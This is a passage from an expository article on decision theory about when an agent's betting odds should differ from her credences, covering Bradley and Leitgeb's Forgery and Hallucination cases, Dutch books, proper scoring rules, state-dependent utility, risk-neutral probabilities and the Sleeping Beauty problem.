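# When an agent's reported credences and its action-guiding probabilities should come apart

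## How does a probability normally guide a choice?

In decision theory, the study of rational choice, a person normally uses the same probability to report how strongly she believes an event will happen and to decide what to do about it. A traveller who thinks rain is 70% likely can tell a friend "70%" and use that number to decide whether to pack an umbrella. In some situations, though, using a reasonable probability in this way leads to a bad bet.

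*When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* (Bradley and Leitgeb 2006) describes a case called Forgery. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a bookmaker then offers an even-money bet of, say, £10 that it landed heads. If it landed tails, the money on both sides is real. If it landed heads, a trickster has swapped everyone's banknotes for worthless copies that neither party can tell from real ones. The bettor knows the rules of the trick but not which notes she is holding. The offer looks the same either way, so her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. An even-money bet would normally be fair at that credence, but she should refuse this one because she will either lose £10 of real money or win worthless paper. Better odds would only win her more worthless paper, so she should bet as if heads had probability 0 while still believing it to degree 1/2.

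### Credence, odds and expected utility

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A reported probability is the number an agent states when asked how likely something is. It may differ from her credence, as when a consultant privately gives a project a 60% chance of success but tells the client 80%. The action-guiding probability is the number that yields the right choice when the agent uses it in the simple calculation for a single bet. In Forgery, the credence in heads is 1/2 and the action-guiding probability is 0.

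The simple calculation goes like this. Suppose a bet wins W if an event happens and loses L if it doesn't, and the agent gives the event probability p. She should accept if

p × W > (1 − p) × L.

At a probability of 0.4, a bet that wins £20 or loses £10 is worth taking, since the expected gain (0.4 × £20 = £8) exceeds the expected loss (0.6 × £10 = £6). At 0.3 it isn't, since the expected gain is £6 and the expected loss is £7. The two are equal when p = L/(W + L), where p is the probability of winning, W the amount won and L the amount lost. Here that is 1/3. The odds at which they are equal are the agent's fair betting odds, and at those odds she should be indifferent between taking the bet and refusing it. For a ticket that pays £1 if an event with probability p happens and nothing otherwise, the fair price is p pounds.

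This is a special case of maximising expected utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards, and an option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Money can stand in for utility only if each extra pound is worth as much to the agent as the last.

Choices that involve no bookmaker work the same way. In Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017), Alice is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it has a utility of −1 if it rains and −2 if it stays dry. Leaving it at home has a utility of −4 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. If her credence in rain is x, carrying the umbrella has expected utility −x − 2(1 − x), or x − 2, and leaving it at home has expected utility −4x. Carrying it has the higher expected utility when x is greater than 2/5. Carrying the umbrella is therefore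 in effect a bet on rain, and this decision depends only on whether Alice's credence is above or below 2/5.

### Measuring belief by betting

One can also run the calculation backwards and infer a credence from the bets an agent is willing to take. Frank Ramsey did this in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and Bruno de Finetti, who developed his theory independently, gave the approach a classic statement in *La prévision* (1937). Both defined degrees of belief in terms of preferences between options such as bets, rather than just using bets to measure them. De Finetti insisted that every magnitude in the theory have a procedure for measuring it.

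If a credence is just a disposition to bet, an agent's credences must match its betting odds, and the bettor in Forgery must have a credence of 0 in heads. Few philosophers now accept this strict definition. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, points out that an agent could have beliefs but no preferences. If such an agent were more confident of "P" than of "P or Q", something would be wrong with its beliefs, even though it made no bets. He proposes a looser link, on which a credence of 2/3 "sanctions" a bet at 2:1 as fair, other things being equal. Bradley and Leitgeb also need only a link of this kind, and their paper is about which other things must be equal.

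The betting tradition's best-known product is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together lose her money whatever happens. In an example from Peterson's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain today and 0.6 that it won't. She therefore regards 50 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.10 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains. If her credences added up to only 0.9, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for 90 cents and collect the $1.

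The Dutch book argument is supposed to show that credences ought to obey the laws of probability, which require the credences in a claim and its negation to sum to 1. As Hájek explains in *Dutch Book Arguments*, this takes two theorems. The first is that betting prices that break the laws of probability always expose the agent to some Dutch book. The second is the converse, that prices that obey the laws never do. People often forget the converse, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved separately in 1955, but the argument is incomplete without it, because obeying the laws might offer no protection.

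Hardly anyone disputes the mathematics of Dutch book theorems, but philosophers disagree about what a sure loss has to do with rational belief. An agent with incoherent credences will lose no money if she turns down every bet or never meets a bookmaker who can exploit her. Christensen replies that the guaranteed loss is only a symptom of a defect in the odds, and so in the beliefs that sanction them. Hájek questions whether the values of separate bets can simply be added together. Two small prizes may each be useless to someone who needs a bus fare, while the pair is worth a lot to her, so the value of a package need not be the sum of the values of its parts. Mahtani is more sceptical. In *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, she finds so many defensible readings of a "guaranteed" loss that she doubts whether the theorems can justify any principle of rationality.

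The first premise of the Dutch book argument links belief to action by assuming that an agent's credences match her betting prices. Hájek lists circumstances in which the two need not match. In one, the agent sees a correlation between the claim and some aspect of the bet on it, such as its price, its stake or even the fact that she places it. A Dutch book then shows that she shouldn't accept all the bets, but not that her beliefs are at fault, because they may never have justified accepting those bets.

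### Grading forecasts

Another way to find out a credence is to ask for it and grade the answer. An obvious test is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives probability p happen in a fraction p of cases, so that it rains on 70% of the days for which she said 70%. Calibration alone is a weak test. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

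The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is more demanding. It is the squared distance between the forecast q and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (y − q)².

Lower Brier scores are better. A 0.7 forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and a forecaster's score is the average over all her forecasts. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) note in *Weighted Brier Score* that this average reflects both her calibration and her discrimination, which is the degree to which she gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

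A forecaster who wants a good Brier score should say what she thinks. Suppose her credence is p and she reports q. She expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Her report does not affect p(1 − p), which comes from her own uncertainty. The remaining term is zero if she reports q = p and positive for every other report. If her credence is 0.7, her expected score is 0.21 when she reports 0.7, 0.25 when she reports 0.9, and 0.30 when she reports 1. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting one's credence gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

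Many natural-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting it honestly but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so she does best by pretending to be certain. Levinstein gives a starker example, in which someone draws a ball at random from an urn holding one red, one green and one blue ball. An agent who gives each colour probability 1/3 has a total distance of 4/3 from the truth, whichever ball is drawn. An agent who gives every colour probability 0 has a total distance of only 1, so she counts as more accurate, even though she is certain that no ball of any colour will appear. Squaring the distances before adding them gives the first agent 2/3 and the second 1, so the first now counts as more accurate.

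The scoring and betting approaches are closely related. De Finetti argued for coherent credences both from gambling losses and from a quadratic score like Brier's, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, give conditions under which other strictly proper scores lead to the same result. One of these is the logarithmic score, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, connect this score to a bet. A gambler puts a fraction q of her wealth on an event and the rest against it, at even odds. With £100 and q = 0.8, she ends up with £160 if the event happens and £40 if it doesn't. The logarithm of the factor by which her wealth grows is, up to a constant, the logarithmic score, and its expected value is highest when q equals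 the true probability.

### Why one number usually serves both purposes

Mark Schervish found the general connection between scores and decisions and published it in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). The paper starts from the fact that any yes-or-no decision can be put in a standard form. In Alice's umbrella decision, she loses at least 1 if it rains, whatever she does, so that 1 doesn't affect her choice. Subtracting it leaves a loss of 2 if she carries the umbrella on a dry day and a loss of 3 if she gets wet. Dividing both by their sum gives 2/5 for the false alarm, which is the same as her cutoff, and 3/5 for the miss.

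In general, let the loss be c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss, with c between 0 and 1. With credence p, the expected loss is (1 − p)c from acting and p(1 − c) from not acting, so acting is better exactly when p > c. Tammet and colleagues apply this to an automated system that decides whether to send an answer for human review. If the probability of a fault is 0.30, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40%.

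A single decision of this kind is a crude test of a probability. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, the loss at one threshold gives a score that is proper but not strictly proper, since it treats all forecasts on the same side of the threshold alike. But suppose an agent doesn't yet know which decision she will face, and counts every threshold from 0 to 1 equally. She will act on the number q, so she acts whenever q > c. Her average loss is then:

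- If the event happens, she misses it at every c from q up to 1: ∫ (1 − c) dc from q to 1 = (1 − q)²/2.
- If it doesn't, she raises a false alarm at every c from 0 up to q: ∫ c dc from 0 to q = q²/2.
- In both cases this equals (y − q)²/2, half the Brier score.

The Brier score measures both a forecast's accuracy and how badly someone would do by using it to make decisions. If a forecaster's credence is 0.7 but she reports 0.9, someone who acts on the report goes wrong, judged by the forecaster's credence, only at thresholds c between 0.7 and 0.9. The expected loss at each of these thresholds is c − 0.7. Averaged over all thresholds, the loss is 0.02, which is half the 0.04 that the exaggeration adds to the forecaster's expected Brier score.

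The equation is older than 1989. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace the integral form to work by Emir Shuford and colleagues in 1966, and credit Schervish with seeing it as a sum over decision problems with different costs. (Their statement of the Brier result omits the factor of one half, which doesn't affect how forecasters rank.) Schervish's theorem shows that, under mild technical conditions, any proper score, not just the Brier score, is a weighted average of these threshold losses. The score is strictly proper if every range of thresholds gets some weight. The logarithmic score, for example, has weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is largest when c is near 0 or 1. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) contains an accessible proof of the theorem.

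Levinstein concludes that the right score for an agent depends on the decisions she expects to face. Equal weights suit someone who will be offered a ticket that pays $2 if an event happens, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2, but not a homeowner considering fire insurance, for whom the difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 matters a great deal. Medical statisticians have similarly complained that the Brier score averages over trade-offs no doctor would contemplate. Zhu and colleagues respond by changing the weights, and Flores and colleagues by averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. The drawback of a restricted range is that forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 get the same score, because both lead to the same action at every threshold in the range.

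This reweighting gives no one a reason to act on a number other than her credence. Her credence minimises her expected loss at each threshold separately, so it also minimises any weighted average of those losses, which is why one number is usually enough. Simulations by Tammet and colleagues show that a bad number can go undetected if it is tested at only one threshold. In the simulations, the correct way to combine two reports was to multiply their odds. Simply averaging the reports did equally well at a threshold of 1/2, but at a threshold of 0.2 its loss was 0.182 per decision, compared with an achievable minimum of 0.165.

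### When the argument applies

The derivation relies on some conditions that are easy to overlook because everyday decisions usually meet them.

- The stakes don't depend on the outcome in a way that the calculation leaves out. In Forgery the bet has a face value of £10 each way, but a win is worth nothing. An agent who enters W = 0 can keep her credence of 1/2 and still get the right answer. If she enters the face value, she needs a different probability.
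- The number of bets is fixed. Suppose an agent will make an even-money £10 bet on heads once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each bet looks fair at 1/2, but accepting them all has an expected value of ½ × £10 − ½ × £20 = −£5. The Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about memory loss, has this structure.
- The choice isn't evidence about the event. Alice learns nothing about the weather from her own decision to carry an umbrella. Levinstein contrasts the credence that you will get a promotion with the credence that you will get it supposing you bribe your boss.
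- The report doesn't affect the event. The proof that honesty is the best policy held p still while q varied. A published forecast of a bank run may help to start one (a case of performative prediction), and then p moves with q.

Levinstein explicitly assumes that neither an agent's acts nor her credences influence the event, and that she doesn't value holding particular beliefs for their own sake. Bradley and Leitgeb add that the size or existence of a bet must not be correlated with the outcome in a way that the agent can't detect when she bets.

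Decision theorists disagree about which probability to use when a choice is evidence about the event. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates options by what they would cause, while evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates them by how good the outcome is likely to be given that one takes them. The dispute doesn't matter for Alice's choice, because rain is just as likely if she carries an umbrella as if she doesn't.

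To call a bet bad in a disputed case, we need a standard that doesn't assume what the agent should believe when the offer arrives. A common one is the ex ante best policy, the plan with the highest expected utility judged before the agent makes any observations in the situation. Before the coin toss in Forgery, a plan to accept the bet has an expected value of ½ × £0 − ½ × £10 = −£5, and a plan to refuse has an expected value of zero. Refusing is therefore the better plan, and we can work that out without knowing what the bettor will believe once she has the notes in her hand.

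## When should someone bet at odds that differ from her beliefs?

The forged banknotes in Forgery hide how the coin landed from the bettor. Bradley and Leitgeb start with a simpler case, in which a bookmaker offers a bet on heads only if the coin has already landed tails. A bettor who knew this rule would refuse the bet at any odds. But she could also infer from the offer that the coin had landed tails, so her credence in heads would fall to about 0 and her refusal would fit her credence. With the forgeries, she learns nothing from the offer, so her credence stays at 1/2, but she should still refuse.

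### Hallucination

Bradley and Leitgeb's other case, Hallucination, replaces the worthless bet with one that doesn't exist. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and the bettor then seems to receive two even-money offers, one after the other, to bet that it landed heads. If it landed tails, both offers are real. If it landed heads, one is real and she hallucinates the other, so she keeps any money she seems to stake on it. She can't tell a hallucinated offer from a real one, and she doesn't know whether the hallucination would come first or second.

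Her experiences are the same either way, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. Bradley and Leitgeb divide each half equally between the two offers. If the stake is s, an offer that she accepts has four possible results:

| Coin | Offer | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | Real, the first of two | 1/4 | −s |
| Tails | Real, the second of two | 1/4 | −s |
| Heads | Real | 1/4 | +s |
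| Heads | Hallucinated | 1/4 | 0 |

The expected value is ¼(−s) + ¼(−s) + ¼(s) + ¼(0) = −s/4. With a £10 stake, she loses an average of £2.50 each time she accepts. Evaluating the whole plan gives the same answer. If she accepts both offers, she wins £10 on heads and loses £20 on tails, an expected loss of £5 over two offers.

Bradley and Leitgeb divide the probabilities equally by using a principle of indifference that Adam Elga proposed for situations an agent can't tell apart. The hallucination case doesn't really need this principle. A bettor who keeps count knows when she is facing the first offer. If the hallucination is equally likely to come first or second, at that offer she gives probability 1/2 to tails and a real bet, 1/4 to heads and a real bet, and 1/4 to heads and a hallucination. The expected value is again −s/4, so the result doesn't depend on any puzzle about who she is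 or what time it is.

Bradley and Leitgeb trace both cases to one condition. The size or existence of the bet is correlated with the event, and the agent can't tell how large the bet in front of her is, or whether it exists. Both parts matter. If the trickster in Forgery had decided whether to swap the notes by tossing a second coin, half the wins and half the losses would be worthless, and even odds would be fair. If the bettor could recognise a forgery, her credence would change when she looked at the money. (The proviso at the end of their paper is about an agent who is unaware of the correlation. That can't be quite right, because the bettor in Forgery knows about the correlation. What she doesn't know is which bet she has been offered.)

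### A formula for uneven stakes

Bradley and Leitgeb don't give a general formula, but one is easy to derive. Let p be the agent's credence in an event. If she accepts every offer, let n1 be the number of real bets she makes if the event is true, and n0 the number if it is false. Each bet wins W if the event is true and loses L if it is false. The expected value of accepting every offer is

p × n1 × W − (1 − p) × n0 × L.

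This is zero, and the bets are fair, when

L : W = p × n1 : (1 − p) × n0.

The corresponding action-guiding probability is q = p × n1 / (p × n1 + (1 − p) × n0). When n1 and n0 are equal, they cancel and q equals the credence p. In Forgery, n1 is 0 and n0 is 1, so q is 0. In Hallucination, n1 is 1 and n0 is 2, so q is 1/3 and a fair bet risks £10 to win £20. If the bets vary in size, n1 and n0 can stand for the total amounts at stake.

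Suppose 100 people go through Hallucination and accept every offer. About 50 of the coins land heads, producing about 50 real bets, and about 50 land tails, producing about 100. A credence of 1/2 in heads is calibrated across tosses, but the calibrated betting odds across real bets are 1/3, because the coin lands heads in only a third of those bets.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a credence on new evidence, but with numbers of bets in place of the probabilities of the evidence. This helps to explain a more familiar exception, the better-informed bookmaker. Suppose a bettor has a credence of 1/2 that a horse will win, and she promises to bet on it at even money with anyone who asks. A bookmaker who talks to the stable staff accepts her offer in 20% of the cases where the horse will win and 80% of the cases where it will lose. With n1 = 0.2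 and n0 = 0.8, she should have bet as if the horse's chance were 0.2. If she can wait until the bookmaker approaches her before deciding, Bayes' theorem also gives her a new credence of 0.2. Her odds therefore differ from her credence only when she has to commit in advance.

Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, suggests that a sensible agent will protect herself by refusing to bet either way at odds within some range around her credence. She then has no fair odds as Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) define them in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, because she must be willing to take either side of a bet at fair odds. Dutch book arguments usually exclude the problem by stipulation. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, for example, describes an agent who commits herself to bets at her announced odds, but whose opponent knows nothing about the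 world that she doesn't.

### When money is worth more in some outcomes

Real money can also lose its value if the event being bet on happens. According to Rees, the bookmaker William Hill reportedly took £119 in bets, at a million to one, that the Large Hadron Collider would end the world. However worried the customers were, they had no reason to bet, because they could never have spent the winnings.

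Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives a less extreme example. An expert on a remote country's politics believes a certain candidate will win the election, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any money she received afterwards. She would pay nothing for a bet on him, so someone who inferred her beliefs from her bets would wrongly conclude that she gave him no chance.

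Economists call this state-dependent utility, where a "state" is a way the world might turn out. The formula above still works if we replace n1 and n0 with how much an extra pound is worth to the agent if the event happens and if it doesn't. Baccelli applies the idea to Mr Smith, whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. His credence that it will succeed is 1/2. If she died, each pound would be worth half as much to him. His fair odds on success are then ½ × 1 : ½ × ½, or 2 : 1, so he should bet as if success had probability 2/3.

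Sometimes no single set of odds can guide all of someone's bets, because the right odds depend on the size of the prize. Suppose a prize of x pounds would be worth x to Mr Smith if his wife survived her operation but only √x if she died, because grief would make him cautious. He can bet on the operation failing, which he thinks is 50% likely, or on another event that he thinks is 10% likely and that can happen only if the operation succeeds. With a prize of £100, the bet on failure is worth ½ × √100 = 5 to him and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the bet on the less likely event. With a prize of £9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, and his preference reverses. An observer therefore couldn't work out from his bets which event he thought more likely.

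### Why choices can't separate belief from value

Mr Smith can in principle consult his own beliefs and values, but an observer who sees only his choices has to infer both at once. In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2025) describes a woman whose husband has been paralysed by a neurological illness and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, for a net gain of $90,000. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her credence that he will recover must be 0.9. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her when he is well, her credence must be 0.75, and if it is worth nine times as much, 0.5.

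Observing more choices of this kind wouldn't help, because expected utility depends only on the products of probabilities and utilities. An observer who raises the probability of a state and lowers the utilities there in proportion will predict the same choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying certain axioms fix a unique probability for every event, but only by assuming that utility doesn't depend on the state. Without that assumption, Baccelli argues, preferences show only that the agent gives some probability above zero to any event in which she cares what she receives.

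Fair betting odds can differ from a person's credences, as Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane argued in a 1990 paper, *When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief*. Suppose a dollar will be worth 100 yen if an event happens and 200 yen if it doesn't. An agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and one that pays $1 if it doesn't, so her credence in the event seems to be 1/2. But in yen, she is indifferent between 100 yen if it happens and 200 yen if it doesn't, so her credence seems to be 2/3. At most one of these can be her credence. Which one depends on which currency, if either, has the same value to her whether or not the event happens, and we can't determine that from her bets.

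Paying people for accurate reports has the same problem. The proof that a proper scoring rule rewards honesty assumes that a point is worth the same to the agent whatever happens, which may be false if the points are money. Tsakas shows that an agent with no aversion to risk who is paid by a quadratic score like Brier's does best to report the odds she would bet at. If the wife's credence in recovery is 1/2 and a dollar is worth three times as much to her when her husband is well, her best report is 3/4. Her report then differs from her credence even though it cannot affect his health.

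Tsakas proposes asking her about something else, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband joins a trial that gives half the patients a new drug and the rest a placebo, and no one tells her which he received. Once his health is settled, she has no reason to care which it was. A scored question can therefore elicit her honest credence that he got the drug, first supposing that he recovers (say 0.8) and then supposing that he doesn't (say 0.4). She knows his overall chance of getting it was 0.5. If her credence in his recovery is x, then 0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5, so x = 0.25. Her probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.05. Her credence that he would recover without the drug is this divided by the 0.5 chance of a placebo, or 0.1.

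The method assumes that she accepts the 50% figure, thinks the placebo does nothing and doesn't mind the drug for its own sake. Choices alone can't confirm these assumptions, though they are much easier to believe than the assumption that she doesn't care whether her husband recovers. Baccelli prefers an approach from Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, in which the agent ranks imaginary lotteries with given probabilities over outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". These rankings show what money is worth to him in each state, and we can then work out his beliefs from his ordinary bets. But nobody can offer Mr Smith a lottery over his wife's survival, so this approach has to go beyond observable choices.

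### Risk-neutral probabilities

Financial markets produce probabilities that mix belief with value. Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues (2015), in *Market-Based Probabilities*, describe an economy in which households can trade, for each possible state, a ticket that pays one unit of consumption if that state occurs. In equilibrium, a ticket's price is proportional to the state's probability multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption in that state, which is the value of consuming a little more. Dividing each price by the sum of all the prices gives numbers that add up to 1. Economists call these risk-neutral probabilities, because someone indifferent to risk would find the prices fair only if these were her beliefs.

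Suppose an economy has two possible states, recession and growth. Everyone thinks a recession is 20% likely, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to people during a recession as during growth.

| State | Credence | Value of an extra dollar | Product | Risk-neutral probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| Growth | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 2/3 |

If we ignore interest, a ticket that pays $1 in a recession costs about 33 cents. Its buyers get back 20 cents on average, but they pay the extra because the money arrives when they need it most. *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (2026) describes a corresponding division in finance between the probabilities used to forecast returns and the risk-neutral probabilities used to price derivatives.

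The risk-neutral numbers obey the laws of probability, so a trader who prices tickets by them is safe from a Dutch book. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2006), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Prevision and Asset Pricing*, explore the connection between de Finetti's coherence and arbitrage, or riskless profit. But prices based on 1/5 and 4/5 would be just as coherent as prices based on 1/3 and 2/3, so coherence can't show which pair people believe.

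Feldman and colleagues argue that policymakers should use risk-neutral probabilities to weigh costs and benefits. For example, a programme might cost each household 25 cents whatever happens and pay it $1 in a recession. If a recession has a 20% chance, the programme looks like a waste of money. But if a dollar is worth twice as much to households in a recession, the risk-neutral probability is 1/3, which makes the programme worthwhile. The full calculation gives the same answer, because the benefit is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the cost is worth 0.25 × (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.3.

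Critics object that these probabilities forecast less well than statistical models. Feldman and colleagues reply that the usual measures of forecasting error give no extra weight to the outcomes households most want to insure against, so those measures are the wrong test for a policymaker. That seems right, but it doesn't justify publishing 1/3 as the chance of a recession. Their argument also depends on markets covering every relevant risk, as they make explicit in a later version of the paper. *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* describes a single risk-neutral probability as unrealistic for climate risk and AI risk, among others, because traders can only partly insure against them.

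Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, call for similar care. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists compensation for risk, trading fees and out-of-date quotes among the things besides belief that can affect their prices. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, still concluded that forecasts from Kalshi, a large American prediction market, are a valuable benchmark for researchers and policymakers. State-dependent utility should distort prices little when an event barely affects the traders' lives, since a dollar is then worth about the same to them either way, so a contract on a deep recession is more suspect than one on a film award.

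### Has only a shortcut failed?

All of these agents can reach the right decision with their ordinary credences, as long as they describe the outcomes fully. The bettor in Forgery values a win at 0, the bettor in Hallucination values the imaginary bet at 0, and Mr Smith counts each pound at half its value if his wife dies. The bettor facing an informed bookmaker updates her credence when the bookmaker approaches her, or allows for the approach in advance. On this deflationary view, expected-utility theory works with a single notion of probability, and the mistake is to read fair odds straight off a credence by taking the bet at face value.

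Rees asks whether decision theory should rest on credences or on betting odds, and finds problems with both. The problem with odds somewhat supports the deflationary view. Rees thinks acting on the right odds always maximises utility, but admits that in the difficult cases we can find those odds only by working backwards from the most profitable decision. If so, the action-guiding probability comes out of the calculation and can't replace the credence that went into it.

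When the economist Robert Aumann put a case like Mr Smith's to him, Savage similarly proposed treating "$50 and the operation has failed" and "$50 and the operation has succeeded" as different outcomes, each with its own utility. Baccelli objects that Savage's method for measuring belief requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, which would now include absurd ones, such as receiving "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation has failed. He also objects that the proposal rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists study it without difficulty. Savage conceded in the correspondence that the problem was serious, but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

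These are objections to a way of measuring beliefs, and they don't affect a bettor who already knows her own credences and values. The deflationary reply therefore works as advice to the agent in Forgery, Hallucination and cases where the value of money varies, but it doesn't help an observer who wants to infer the agent's credences from her bets.

Describing the payoffs more fully isn't enough when the bet affects the event. Rees gives the example of a snooker player whose credence that she will pot a ball is 0.2. She might refuse to stake £1,000 on it at 4:1, because the pressure could make her miss. To decide whether to bet, she needs the probability that she will pot the ball with £1,000 at stake, which may not be 0.2.

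The reply is also harder to apply to Sleeping Beauty, which Bradley and Leitgeb regard as a small step from Hallucination. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking, and each time she can bet on heads. In Hallucination, a bettor who considers one offer by itself can see that it might be imaginary, and the 0 in the table makes even odds unfair. Beauty's offers are all real, so if her credence in heads is 1/2 and she considers one £10 bet by itself, she sees an even chance of winning or losing £10. The extra loss appears only when she adds up the bets she would make on both days, so to get the right answer from a credence of 1/2, she has to evaluate a plan for all her wakings. Bradley and Leitgeb devised their cases to answer Hitchcock (2004), who argues in *Beauty and the Bets* from a Dutch book to a credence of 1/3, though Draper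 and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, find their criticism unconvincing.

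## What should Sleeping Beauty believe, and at what odds should she bet?

Adam Elga gave the Sleeping Beauty problem its standard form in a 2000 paper. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it, so she can't tell a Tuesday waking from a Monday one. She knows all this beforehand. Her credence in heads on Sunday is 1/2, and Elga asked what it should be when she wakes.

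When she wakes, she could be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. Her belief about the day is self-locating, which means it is about who, where or when she is rather than what the world is like. Philosophers disagree about how uncertainty of this kind should affect her credence in heads.

### Thirders, halfers and double halfers

Elga argued that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. If the coin landed tails, she has no way to tell Monday from Tuesday, so she should give those two situations equal credence. Suppose someone then tells her that it is Monday. The researchers don't need the result until Tuesday, so they could toss the coin on Monday night. Her credence in heads should then be 1/2, because the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. So heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday must have had equal credence before she was told.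 All three situations are therefore equally likely, and heads gets 1/3. People who accept this answer are called thirders.

David Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2. She was certain on Sunday that she would wake up, so waking gives her no new evidence about the coin and no reason to change her credence. If she then learns that it is Monday, she can rule out tails-and-Tuesday, and conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning from evidence, raises her credence in heads from 1/2 to (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3. If the toss is still to come, she is now 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads. Lewis accepted this awkward consequence.

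Double halfers say that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes and still 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. To get this result, they must give up ordinary conditionalisation for self-locating evidence. On their usual rule, Beauty first removes any complete course of events that her evidence excludes, then divides her credence in each remaining one among the times it might be.

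| Position | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, uses an example from Michael Titelbaum to show that the double halfers' rule is unstable. A friend of Beauty's rolls a die. If the result is odd, he shows her red paper on Monday and blue paper on any Tuesday waking, and if it is even, he reverses the colours. If she wakes and sees red, she can rule out heads with an even roll, which leaves heads-and-odd, tails-and-odd and tails-and-even. These were equally likely on Sunday, so the rule now gives heads a probability of 1/3. It gives the same answer if she sees blue, although the colour doesn't indicate how the coin landed. Tossing her own coin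 ten times at each waking would have nearly the same effect, because the chance of getting the same sequence twice is only about one in a thousand. Real mornings always differ in some details, so in practice a double halfer would nearly always end up close to 1/3.

Most published positions are thirder, according to Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*. Ackermans names Nick Bostrom, Christopher Meacham and Joel Pust among the double halfers, and lists Lewis, Darren Bradley (of Bradley and Leitgeb) and Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, as Lewisian halfers. Ackermans also counts Briggs as a double halfer, although Briggs's 2009 thesis makes the answer depend on one's decision theory. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, saw no consensus in sight and noted other options, such as an imprecise credence or one between 1/3 and 1/2.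 Ackermans is a thirder, and the majority is among published positions, so it may not reflect the views of philosophers in general.

### Hitchcock's Dutch book

Hitchcock tried to settle the matter with a Dutch book. His bookmaker goes to sleep when Beauty does and takes the same drug, so he never knows more than she does and has to offer the same bet every time they wake. On Sunday he offers her an even-money bet of £15 on tails, and at each waking he offers her another of £10 on heads.

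| Coin | Sunday bet | Monday bet | Tuesday bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −£15 | +£10 | none | −£5 |
| Tails | +£15 | −£10 | −£10 | −£5 |

If Beauty has a credence of 1/2 in heads throughout and bets accordingly, she finds every bet fair and loses £5 however the coin lands. A small bonus on each bet would make her prefer to take it. If her credence in heads on waking is 1/3, she will ask for £20 in winnings for each £10 she risks. She then gains £5 on heads and loses £5 on tails.

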